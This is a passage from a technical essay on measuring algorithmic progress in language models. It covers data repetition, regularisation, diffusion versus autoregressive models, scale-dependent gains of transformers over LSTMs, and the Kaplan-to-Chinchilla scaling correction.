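The model processes 40 million tokens but learns only as much as it would from 14.9 million new ones. The first four epochs teach it as much as 3.7 million new tokens would, close to the 4 million it processes in them. Epochs 41 to 80 would add only about 1 million, and no number of epochs could bring the total above 16 million.

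This calculation is only an illustration of what early LSTMs gained from repetition, because Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to transformers trained on web text, and their smallest fixed budget was 100 million distinct tokens. Even for transformers, the constant R_D* varies between studies. The later paper *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put it at about 31, which would raise the 14.9 million to about 23 million.

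The formula also implies that extra epochs never do harm, which is false. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that the formula greatly underestimates the loss of runs that fail midway, such as some with 44 epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that such failures are common. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text.

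Chai and Xiong trained transformers of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They compared each run with one that used the same amount of compute on entirely new text. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, was about

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

R is the number of epochs, U the number of distinct tokens, and N the number of parameters including embeddings. With 100 million parameters, 100 million distinct tokens and 8 epochs, z is 7 and the extra loss is 0.16 bits per byte. A regulariser that halved this extra loss would reduce the total by 0.08. With one epoch, z and the extra loss are both zero, so the regulariser would have no extra loss to reduce.

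In both studies, a second epoch was almost as good as new text, but the results differ for later epochs. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, on average, after about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong measured this point at four to ten epochs, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter. They also found that, with the same number of epochs, repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repetitions across the run.

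Neither formula works for the models of 2017. For a 24-million-parameter model trained for 40 passes over a million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula gives an extra loss of about 31 bits per byte, whereas random guessing gives a total loss of only 8 bits per byte. This setting is far outside the range they tested, and LSTMs with strong dropout performed quite well in similar settings.

### Three ways to count training data

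Repetition is also a problem for the eight-month estimate, because Ho and colleagues counted only the size of the dataset in their main analysis. In the example above, 6ND gives 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP if D is the dataset size, but training actually uses 40 times as much, 5.8 × 10^15. At a doubling time of eight months, a 40-fold difference in compute corresponds to about three and a half years of progress.

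Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other definitions of dataset size. One counts all tokens seen during training, and the other discounts repeated tokens because they have diminishing returns. The number of epochs was unknown for about 90 models, which they either dropped or assumed had trained for one epoch.

| Definition of training data | Models with unknown epochs | Median doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
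|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Not relevant | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Tokens seen | Dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Tokens seen | Assumed one epoch | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Tokens with diminishing returns | Dropped | 5.7 | 1.7 to 28.0 |
| Tokens with diminishing returns | Assumed one epoch | 9.2 | 4.8 to 18.1 |

Ho and colleagues conclude that their result is robust to the definition. The intervals overlap, but the medians differ by a factor of 2.6. The treatment of the unknown models affects the result more than the definition does. Dropping those models shortens the median to 3.5 or 5.7 months and widens the interval in both directions.

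The other three medians agree closely partly because of an assumption that about 90 models trained for one epoch. When a model trains for one epoch, its dataset size, tokens seen and discounted tokens are equal, so the assumption makes the definitions more alike. It is also likely to be wrong for early models trained on a small benchmark.

Counting repetitions should make progress look faster. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 300,000 times the size of a one-million-token corpus but only 7,500 times the 40 million tokens a model sees over 40 epochs of that corpus. If data grew less over the years, it explains less of the improvement, and the regression attributes more to algorithms. This may be why the medians fall when Ho and colleagues drop the unknown models. But dropping them also changes the sample, and none of the five fits applies the original definition to the smaller sample, so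 the two effects can't be separated.

The shortest estimate is hard to believe for another reason. Ho and colleagues' published coefficients for tokens seen imply that data efficiency doubled every 2.7 months while parameter efficiency halved every 16 months. Researchers are unlikely to have become steadily worse at using parameters for a decade. Neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero, so the regression is probably again unable to separate the two kinds of progress.

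### Experiments with scarce text since 2025

Researchers have recently returned to small datasets because training compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. They train modern transformers on limited data, as in early language modelling experiments, and regularisation again makes a large difference.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. They began with a standard recipe, tuning the learning rate and number of epochs but keeping the usual weight decay of 0.1. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

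Tuning weight decay as well made the larger model better. Large models had done worse under the standard recipe only because it regularised them too weakly for so little text. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. With this tuning, loss fell steadily with model size, and the fitted curve gives a loss of 3.60 at 300 million parameters, 3.47 at 1.4 billion and 3.43 in the limit of infinite size.

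Kim and colleagues got an even larger gain from ensembling, which meant training several models that differed only in their random seeds and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each outperformed the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The researchers then extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models and estimated that their best recipe needs 5.17 times less data than the standard one.

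This is a gain in data efficiency that requires much more compute. Training the three models for 16 epochs each uses about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. A single pass over 200 million tokens with 20 tokens per parameter would use 1.2 × 10^16, over a thousand times less. A developer with plenty of new text would do better to spend the extra compute on a larger model and more text, so the method can be a major advance only when text is scarce.

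In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with 100 million tokens. They adjusted weight decay and other settings to the model's size and number of epochs, and also used ensembles. Their loss was more than 0.15 nats lower than with earlier recipes, a 14% fall in perplexity. The earlier recipes kept such settings fixed, and their loss could rise as compute grew. Chai and Xiong also used one fixed recipe, so the steep penalty they measured for repeating data may partly reflect weak regularisation.

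### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Repetition can also reverse the ranking of two kinds of model. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change with each pass over the same text, so the model gets a somewhat different task each time.

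Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, using the same transformer backbone and training settings. The table shows validation losses for the models trained on 100 million tokens.

| Training | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch, compute-optimal size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best result with repetition | 3.71 (50 epochs) | 3.55 (500 epochs) |

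The autoregressive model won easily after one epoch, but diffusion won when both could repeat the text as often as was useful. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute C at which the two are equal, given U distinct tokens:

log₁₀ U = 0.460 × log₁₀ C − 1.050

For 100 million tokens, the crossover is at about 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Extrapolated to the 3.9 trillion tokens of olmo-mix-1124, it rises to about 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, 45,000 times the 10^25 FLOP that Ho and colleagues assumed for the largest models. For one million tokens, it falls to 2 × 10^15 FLOP, less than the 5.8 × 10^15 in the earlier example. These extrapolations go far beyond the data, but if they hold, researchers who had compared the two methods on Penn Treebank could have preferred diffusion, while developers with a modern corpus would prefer autoregressive models.

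The reversal may not come from diffusion itself. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for repeated text. They tried to improve the autoregressive models by randomly dropping attention weights or hiding input tokens, but neither lowered the loss. Training on 16 different token orders instead of one brought an autoregressive model close to diffusion, which suggests that varying the task helps.

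Gao, Luo and colleagues tested other regularisers on models with about 0.6 billion parameters, which they trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. They compared average accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, standard settings | 46.8% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

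With standard settings, the diffusion model did better again, but either change put the autoregressive model ahead. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the overfitting but barely improved benchmark scores, so Prabhudesai and colleagues may have tried the wrong kind. Like the LSTM in 2017, the autoregressive model seemed worse until researchers regularised it properly. The ranking may change again, because Gao, Luo and colleagues don't report results for a diffusion model with the same extra regularisation.

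## Experiments that compare old and new architectures as compute grows

The value of a new method can depend on compute as well as on the supply of text. A transformer may need half of an LSTM's compute at a small scale, a seventh at a larger scale and a hundredth at a still larger one. The preferred regression behind the eight-month estimate largely leaves out this possibility, which is hard to test with published results because hardly anyone trained large LSTMs. Researchers therefore have to train both architectures themselves at several scales.

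*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, compares old and new architectures as compute grows. Epoch AI considers it the most direct evidence that gains depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew nearly fourfold within a fairly narrow range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of large models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of thousands of times. The evidence that the advantage grows with compute is fairly convincing, but the size of the extrapolated total is very uncertain.

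### A gain that depends on compute

Let A be the older method and B the newer one. Suppose that the reducible loss (the part above the irreducible loss) falls with training compute C as k_A × C^(−a) for A and k_B × C^(−b) for B. The constants k_A and k_B set the level of each curve, and the scaling exponents a and b set how fast it falls.

If a developer trains A with compute C, B can reach the same loss with some other amount of compute, C_B, which satisfies

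k_B × C_B^(−b) = k_A × C^(−a)

Solving for C_B gives

C_B = (k_B/k_A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio C/C_B, so

f(C) = (k_A/k_B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two curves are then parallel lines. If B has the larger exponent, the lines spread apart and the gain grows with compute.

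Suppose a/b is 0.8 and the gain is 10 at 10^16 FLOP. The gain grows as C^0.2, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.6. At 10^22 FLOP the gain is 10 × 10^(6 × 0.2), or about 158, even though B hasn't changed. At 10^11 FLOP the gain is 1, and below that the older method is better. Such reversals may occur in practice, since Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

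In this formula, C is the older method's compute. People more often start from a large modern run and ask how much compute the older method would need to match it. In terms of the newer method's compute, the gain is

(k_A/k_B)^(1/a) × C_B^(b/a − 1)

With a/b at 0.8, this grows as C_B^0.25. If B uses 10^22 FLOP, A would need 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 560. A "gain at 10^22 FLOP" could therefore mean either 158 or 560 for the same two curves. Gundlach and colleagues base their totals on the transformer's compute, as in the second formula.

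Gundlach and colleagues distinguish the function f from its value for a particular model. The values for successive models can rise every year while f stays the same, only because each model uses more compute than the last.

### Small gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues first ran small-scale ablations, changing one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, each run used about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each version, then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

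| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the non-linear function inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| Normalising values before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm instead of standard layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67 |

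All of these gains are less than 2x, and they may depend on the experimental setup. Other researchers' estimates of the gain from rotary encoding range from 10% to 70%, and Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on the length of the training sequences.

Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements combined gave a smaller gain than the product of their individual gains, although people often assume that independent gains multiply, so that gains of 2 and 3 make 6. They built a "retro" transformer with the old activation function, word-order encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. The modern transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, whereas multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying the gains gives 21.7.

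The likely reason is that components depend on one another. An old component may work worse in a transformer adapted to newer components than it did alongside its original ones. An ablation that reverts only that component then overstates how much its newer replacement contributed to progress. Similarly, the Adam optimiser helps transformers, but many of the best LSTMs used other optimisers, so its gain doesn't apply to every architecture.

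The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on how the gains are measured. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to runs at several scales. When Gundlach and colleagues instead read the gains from individual training curves, they get 2.7 for the modern transformer over the retro one and 5.9 for the modern transformer over the LSTM. By this second method, multiplying the single gains overstates the improvement between the two transformers by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2.7.

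The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence. It includes the same four changes within the transformer, and the predicted gain is too high by almost the same factor in both comparisons (21.7/7.9 and 3.55/1.33 are both about 2.7). The experiments show that the gains from these four changes overlap, but provide little evidence about whether the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers overlaps with the gains from later improvements.

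Either way, the gains at this scale are far too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues also include other studies' estimates of about 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better training text and 1.6× for better tokenisers. Even if all three multiply fully with the 7.9× gain, the total is only about 76×.

### The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers

To see whether the gains grow with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained each architecture at eight widths. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 11.2 million. All models used text from the same web corpus, C4, with the same tokeniser and 40 training tokens per parameter. This was enough tokens to ensure that every run reached the point where it made the best use of its compute.

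This design avoids the main problems with the published record, and the dataset is large enough to train every model without repeating text. But the sequences were only 128 tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers mainly on tokens later in the sequence, so longer sequences would probably have increased the transformer's advantage.

The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which both architectures need more compute to reach. The gaps between the retro and modern transformers and between Adam and SGD hardly changed with scale. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore appears to have changed the scaling exponent, while later improvements mostly lowered the transformer's loss curve without making it steeper.

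One reason may be the LSTM's fixed-size memory, which limits how much of the earlier text it can use, but the experiments don't test this explanation. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't run separate scaling experiments for every component of the retro transformer. One component could become more valuable with scale while another becomes less valuable, leaving the combined gap almost unchanged.

The 29-fold gap also depends on extending the LSTM's fitted line by roughly a factor of ten in compute. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP to reach the lower loss. An LSTM would need about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, but the largest LSTM run used less than 10^17.

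Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the LSTM line to a narrow range of compute. They used the lowest losses achieved at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but the LSTM runs stopped before 10^17 FLOP, so the data cover at most a tenfold range.

The regression study doesn't rule out such a change in the exponents. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, and these typically predicted losses only slightly worse than their preferred formula did. If the main change was a single jump when researchers adopted the transformer, a formula whose exponents change gradually would also describe it imperfectly.

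### Extrapolating to 2023

Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to the compute of a modern language model, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the typical compute of leading models in 2023, based on Epoch AI's data. Their total also includes gains they didn't measure in their own training runs, such as a factor of 2 for mixture of experts. For the smaller changes, they reduced the gain from each change in line with the overlap they had found.

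The total is 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from two scale-dependent changes, namely the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training tokens. Together they give a factor of about 1,270 (3,360^0.88). All the other improvements combined contribute a factor of only about 2.65.

Figures from the first version of the paper still circulate. For example, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, attributes 91% of the gains at 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the two changes.

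The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues calculated. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers and many small innovations could account for the difference. This is plausible because the 22,000× includes gains from better training text, while the scaling experiments use the same text throughout. The LSTM in those experiments also uses settings that researchers had refined by 2017, so the comparison leaves out some of the progress made before then.

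But the two totals cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000× as progress from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2023. At the 2.83× per year that Gundlach and colleagues quote, eleven years of progress would give about 93,000×, which would raise the unexplained factor from 6.5 to 28.

The result also depends on the choice of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training GPT-3 in 2020 already took about 3.2 × 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over LSTMs grows by 63% per year when compute grows 4.2-fold per year, or roughly as compute to the power 0.34. At GPT-3's compute, the total would be about 10,000×, and at 10^25 FLOP about 32,000×. The total from the same experiments could therefore be below or above 22,000×, depending on which models count as the frontier. Since the 22,000× estimate has a very wide statistical range,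 a close match would be weak evidence for either calculation.

### Whether earlier estimates agree

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought a 7.2× gain, and they mention a 61× gain only as a finding by Hernandez and Brown. Gundlach and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer.

Hernandez and Brown got their 61-fold figure from machine translation. They estimated that a 2014 system took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A transformer matched its quality after about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 61 times less, about 20% of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. In a similar comparison with a better translation system from 2016, a larger transformer needed only 9 times less compute. Both older systems were LSTMs, so much of the 61-fold gain may reflect improvements to LSTM systems between 2014 and 2016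 rather than the transformer itself.

Even with the mistake corrected, the two estimates disagree. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 28.2. In the extrapolation, the better balance between parameters and tokens contributes less than 10× at this scale. For the combined gain to reach 1,270×, the transformer must contribute more than 127×, well above the top of Ho and colleagues' interval.

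The difference may arise because the regression models the transformer's effect as a fixed percentage cut in the loss at every scale. If the transformer's advantage actually grows with compute, and compute grows every year, later transformers will do better than this term predicts. The regression may then attribute some of the extra improvement to its date terms, which represent general progress over time. This would reconcile a low estimate for the transformer with a large gain at scale, but it doesn't confirm the size of the extrapolated gain.

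### How uncertain the extrapolation is

Epoch AI criticises the experiments for extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, and notes that the dependence on scale may change at larger scales. That figure is about right for the transformer, whose largest run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, but much too low for the LSTM. A gain of 3,360× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP means an LSTM would need 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP to match the modern model, which is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

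Over such a wide range of compute, small errors in the exponents become very large errors in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.094 for the transformer. If the gain grows as C^0.34, the LSTM's exponent is about 0.070. The table shows the modern transformer's gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for several LSTM exponents, assuming a gain of 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP and excluding mixture of experts.

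| LSTM exponent | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.065 | about 11,800× |
| 0.070 | about 2,170× |
| 0.075 | about 500× |
| 0.080 | about 140× |
| 0.094 (same as the transformer) | 7.9× |

Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.005 changes the gain by a factor of four or five. Published exponents differ by more than that even for transformers, which researchers have studied far more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a range of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokeniser and slightly different data, and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokeniser and different data.

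The table also shows that the gain would be constant only if the LSTM's true exponent were about a third higher than the estimate. An error that large is possible with such a narrow range of data, but it is more likely that the gain grows, though its size is unknown.

Poor tuning could cause such an error. If the LSTM settings were equally bad at every size, the estimated gain would be too high by a constant factor but would grow at the right rate. If the settings got worse as the models grew, the LSTM's exponent would be too low and the gain would appear to grow faster than it does.

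Gundlach and colleagues put the same effort into tuning learning rates for all three architectures, searching at four or more model sizes and fitting a trend to set the rest. They also turned off dropout, which the LSTM recipe of Melis and colleagues had included. This lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, as expected when there is enough text to avoid repetition.

Most of the other settings still come from Melis and colleagues' model with 10 million parameters, which they had tuned for a small corpus. Such settings didn't transfer well even to another small corpus. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings could shrink the gap or change how it grows. They point out that SGD seemed much worse than Adam for transformers until other researchers found settings that made it nearly as good.

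Another concern is that the transformers gained layers as they became wider, while the LSTMs always had one layer. One layer was reasonable at the sizes tested, where two did worse, but at 20 tokens per parameter, an LSTM trained with 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have about 600 billion parameters in a single layer. A deeper LSTM would probably do better at that size, which would make the transformer's gain smaller. The experiments also leave out improved LSTMs from after 2018. That is sensible for measuring historical progress, but it means the results don't apply to recurrent networks in general.

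The choice of irreducible loss has a fairly small effect on the estimated gain, provided both architectures share it. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 nats from every loss before fitting their lines. The gain depends only on how much compute each architecture needs to reach the same loss, and subtracting a constant doesn't change which losses are the same. A wrong value can still distort the fitted lines, and it distorts the transformer line more because the transformer data extend to lower losses, where the subtraction has a larger proportional effect. If the true value is 1.7 nats, and the LSTM runs centre on a loss of 5 and the transformer runs on 4.5, the ratio of the exponents is about 1% too high and the extrapolated gain about 30% too high, which is a small error compared with those in the table.

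A more serious possibility is that the two architectures have different limits. With the exponents above, the LSTM runs end at a loss of about 4.7, while a transformer with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP reaches about 2.6. The extrapolation assumes that the LSTM's loss would keep falling along the same line to 2.6. If the LSTM's limited memory kept its loss from falling below 2.7, no amount of compute would let it match the transformer, and the gain would be infinite. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may be undefined when a method stops improving.

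These problems bias the result in different directions. Better tuning or deeper LSTMs would reduce the transformer's gain, while longer sequences or a limit on the LSTM's performance would increase it. Larger LSTM runs would help determine how large the gain is. Epoch AI reports that the researchers had little compute, so such experiments may be feasible for a group with more.

### The choice of reference algorithm

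When an algorithm's gain depends on compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with the same method but more compute than the last. Their gain over LSTMs grows by 63% per year, while their gain over dense transformers, in which the whole network processes every token, stays at 2×.

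Both rates describe the same models. The 63% rate arises because LSTMs would fall further behind transformers as compute grows, not because anyone is finding better methods. A developer who already uses transformers gains nothing from this each year beyond the usual benefit of more compute.

The same problem affects effective compute. If actual compute grows 4.2-fold per year, effective compute grows about 6.8-fold (4.2 × 1.63) relative to LSTMs but only 4.2-fold relative to dense transformers. Both calculations predict the same performance if each uses the scaling law for its reference architecture. Growth of 6.8-fold with the LSTM's exponent of 0.070 and growth of 4.2-fold with the transformer's exponent of 0.094 both lower the reducible loss by about 13% per year.

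Taking the growth rate from one reference and the scaling law from another causes an error. Combining 6.8-fold growth with the transformer's exponent predicts a yearly fall of about 17% instead of 13%. This mistake is easy to make because most published scaling laws describe transformers, while long-run estimates of algorithmic progress often include much older architectures.

The finding of zero growth relative to dense transformers depends on the assumption that mixture of experts gives a constant 2× gain. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other studies because such models are hard to train at small scales, and they acknowledge that the gain from newer versions may depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and one of 20× at 10^20. The two are inconsistent, since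 the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but in both the gain increases with compute. If compute (C) grew 4.2-fold per year, even a gain over dense transformers proportional to C^0.1 would rise by about 15% per year.

Comparing methods at a fixed level of compute is another way to separate better methods from larger runs. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400× with the compute of leading models, but would have been 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to the transformer, so the doubling time would be much longer if the comparison began after it.

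## How well small training runs predict large ones

Gundlach and colleagues used models with a few million parameters to estimate a gain at the scale of leading models. Developers also rely on small runs, because they can't afford to test every idea at full size. Researchers have reported that a method's gain can persist, grow or shrink in larger runs. They have also reported reversals, where the method does worse than the one it beat in small runs, but the evidence for these is the thinnest.

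Small runs are fairly reliable for picking the better of two options. They are much less reliable for predicting how large the difference will be with a thousand times more compute, which is what an estimate of algorithmic progress requires. Many of the errors come from badly tuned small models.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues studied how developers should divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and many were far smaller. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times as much compute, a developer should then train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found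 that parameters and tokens should both grow as roughly C^0.5, or about 3.2-fold each for a tenfold increase in compute.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the error using over 900 training runs. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in a set-up close to the original, then corrected its features one after another. The table shows how the exponent for parameters changed on RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages.

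| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Also matching the warm-up to the model's size | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser and batch size for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

The errors were worst for small models. The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also trained every model with a warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more text than some small models should have seen in their whole training. These models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so the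 best amount of text looked too high at small scales and seemed to grow too slowly as scale increased. The batches of about 500,000 tokens also left the best small models with only a few hundred training steps.

Correcting the learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the cause, changed the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the exponent was 0.497 in the last set-up, which used no decay. Correcting the warm-up and optimiser settings lowered the loss a lot for small runs and very little for large ones.

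*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives more weight to the missing embedding parameters. By its fitted formula, embeddings add about 100% to the parameter count of a model with 10 million other parameters, but only about 1% to that of a model with 10 billion. In the paper, Pearce and Song simulated Kaplan and colleagues' study using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. When they left out the embeddings and used models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, even though the true exponent in the simulation was close to 0.5. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

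The two teams disagree about the optimiser. Pearce and Song found that training schedules mattered less than how parameters were counted, but they tested this only on their five tiny models, so Porian and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point. Both teams blame mistakes that nearly disappear in large models.

### How the cost of the error grew

Kaplan and colleagues' rule was almost harmless at the scale of their experiments. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' original scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a model sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule would waste. If M(C) is the compute it uses divided by the compute that a well-balanced model would need for the same loss, then

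M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.3/C^0.0756)^6.512

The formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute used relative to a well-balanced model |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.01× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 3.2 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 11× |

A test at 10^19 FLOP would not have revealed the flaw in the rule for splitting compute between parameters and text. The gain from correcting the rule grows with compute, although it comes from a better split, not a new architecture. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP the gain is 3.7×, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use in their total of 3,360×. Ho and colleagues also found that the gain grows, from about 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 to about 4× at the scale of PaLM, a Google model larger than GPT-3.

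The formula probably overstates what developers wasted. Under the rule, a model with GPT-3's compute would have about 520 billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With GPT-3's actual values, the same scaling law gives a waste of about 3×, not 11×. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants also lowers the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP from 3.7× to about 2.3×.

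### Architectures at different sizes

The best evidence outside text on the switch from LSTMs to transformers comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that the loss of speech models follows a power law in parameters and data, as it does for text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformers' loss in that study fell faster with scale than the LSTMs' did, the same pattern they later found in text.

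Droppo and Elibol also found the same irreducible loss for LSTM and transformer speech models. This makes it somewhat less likely that LSTMs have a higher irreducible loss than transformers in general. But speech models may depend less on distant context than language models do, so an LSTM's limited memory could matter more for text.

However, Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, that found little change in scaling exponents across architectures or optimisers. But *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* compared ten architectures, including several transformer variants and designs without attention, and found that the best one could change with scale, so a ranking at one size may not hold at another.

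*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) separates advances whose value depends on compute from those that help at any scale. As Gundlach and colleagues describe the results, components such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation brought gains of around 1.7×. Sanderson and colleagues suggested that the gain from switching to transformers might depend on scale, and estimated it at 20× to 50× at about 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines give about 77× at 2017 compute levels. Both estimates are well above the 7× from Ho and colleagues' regression, but neither comes from an LSTM trained at large scale.

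A gain can also seem to grow with scale because small experiments are too noisy to detect it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical academic scale, the differences between architectures were barely detectable. With 8 billion parameters, transformers with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens, a gain of about 1.4×. The paper attributes the earlier near-null result to low sensitivity. Models about 80 times smaller had already shown several of the same differences on synthetic tasks designed to test specific skills. A small run on a well-chosen task can therefore be more informative than a larger run on ordinary text, although it may not show how much compute a method will save.

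### Optimisers and their shrinking speed-ups

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the change to each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat each matrix of parameters as a whole. Researchers have often claimed that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser one setting at a time until no further change helped. They defined the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needs.

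Weak baselines explained much of the progress claimed for new optimisers. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimisers. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

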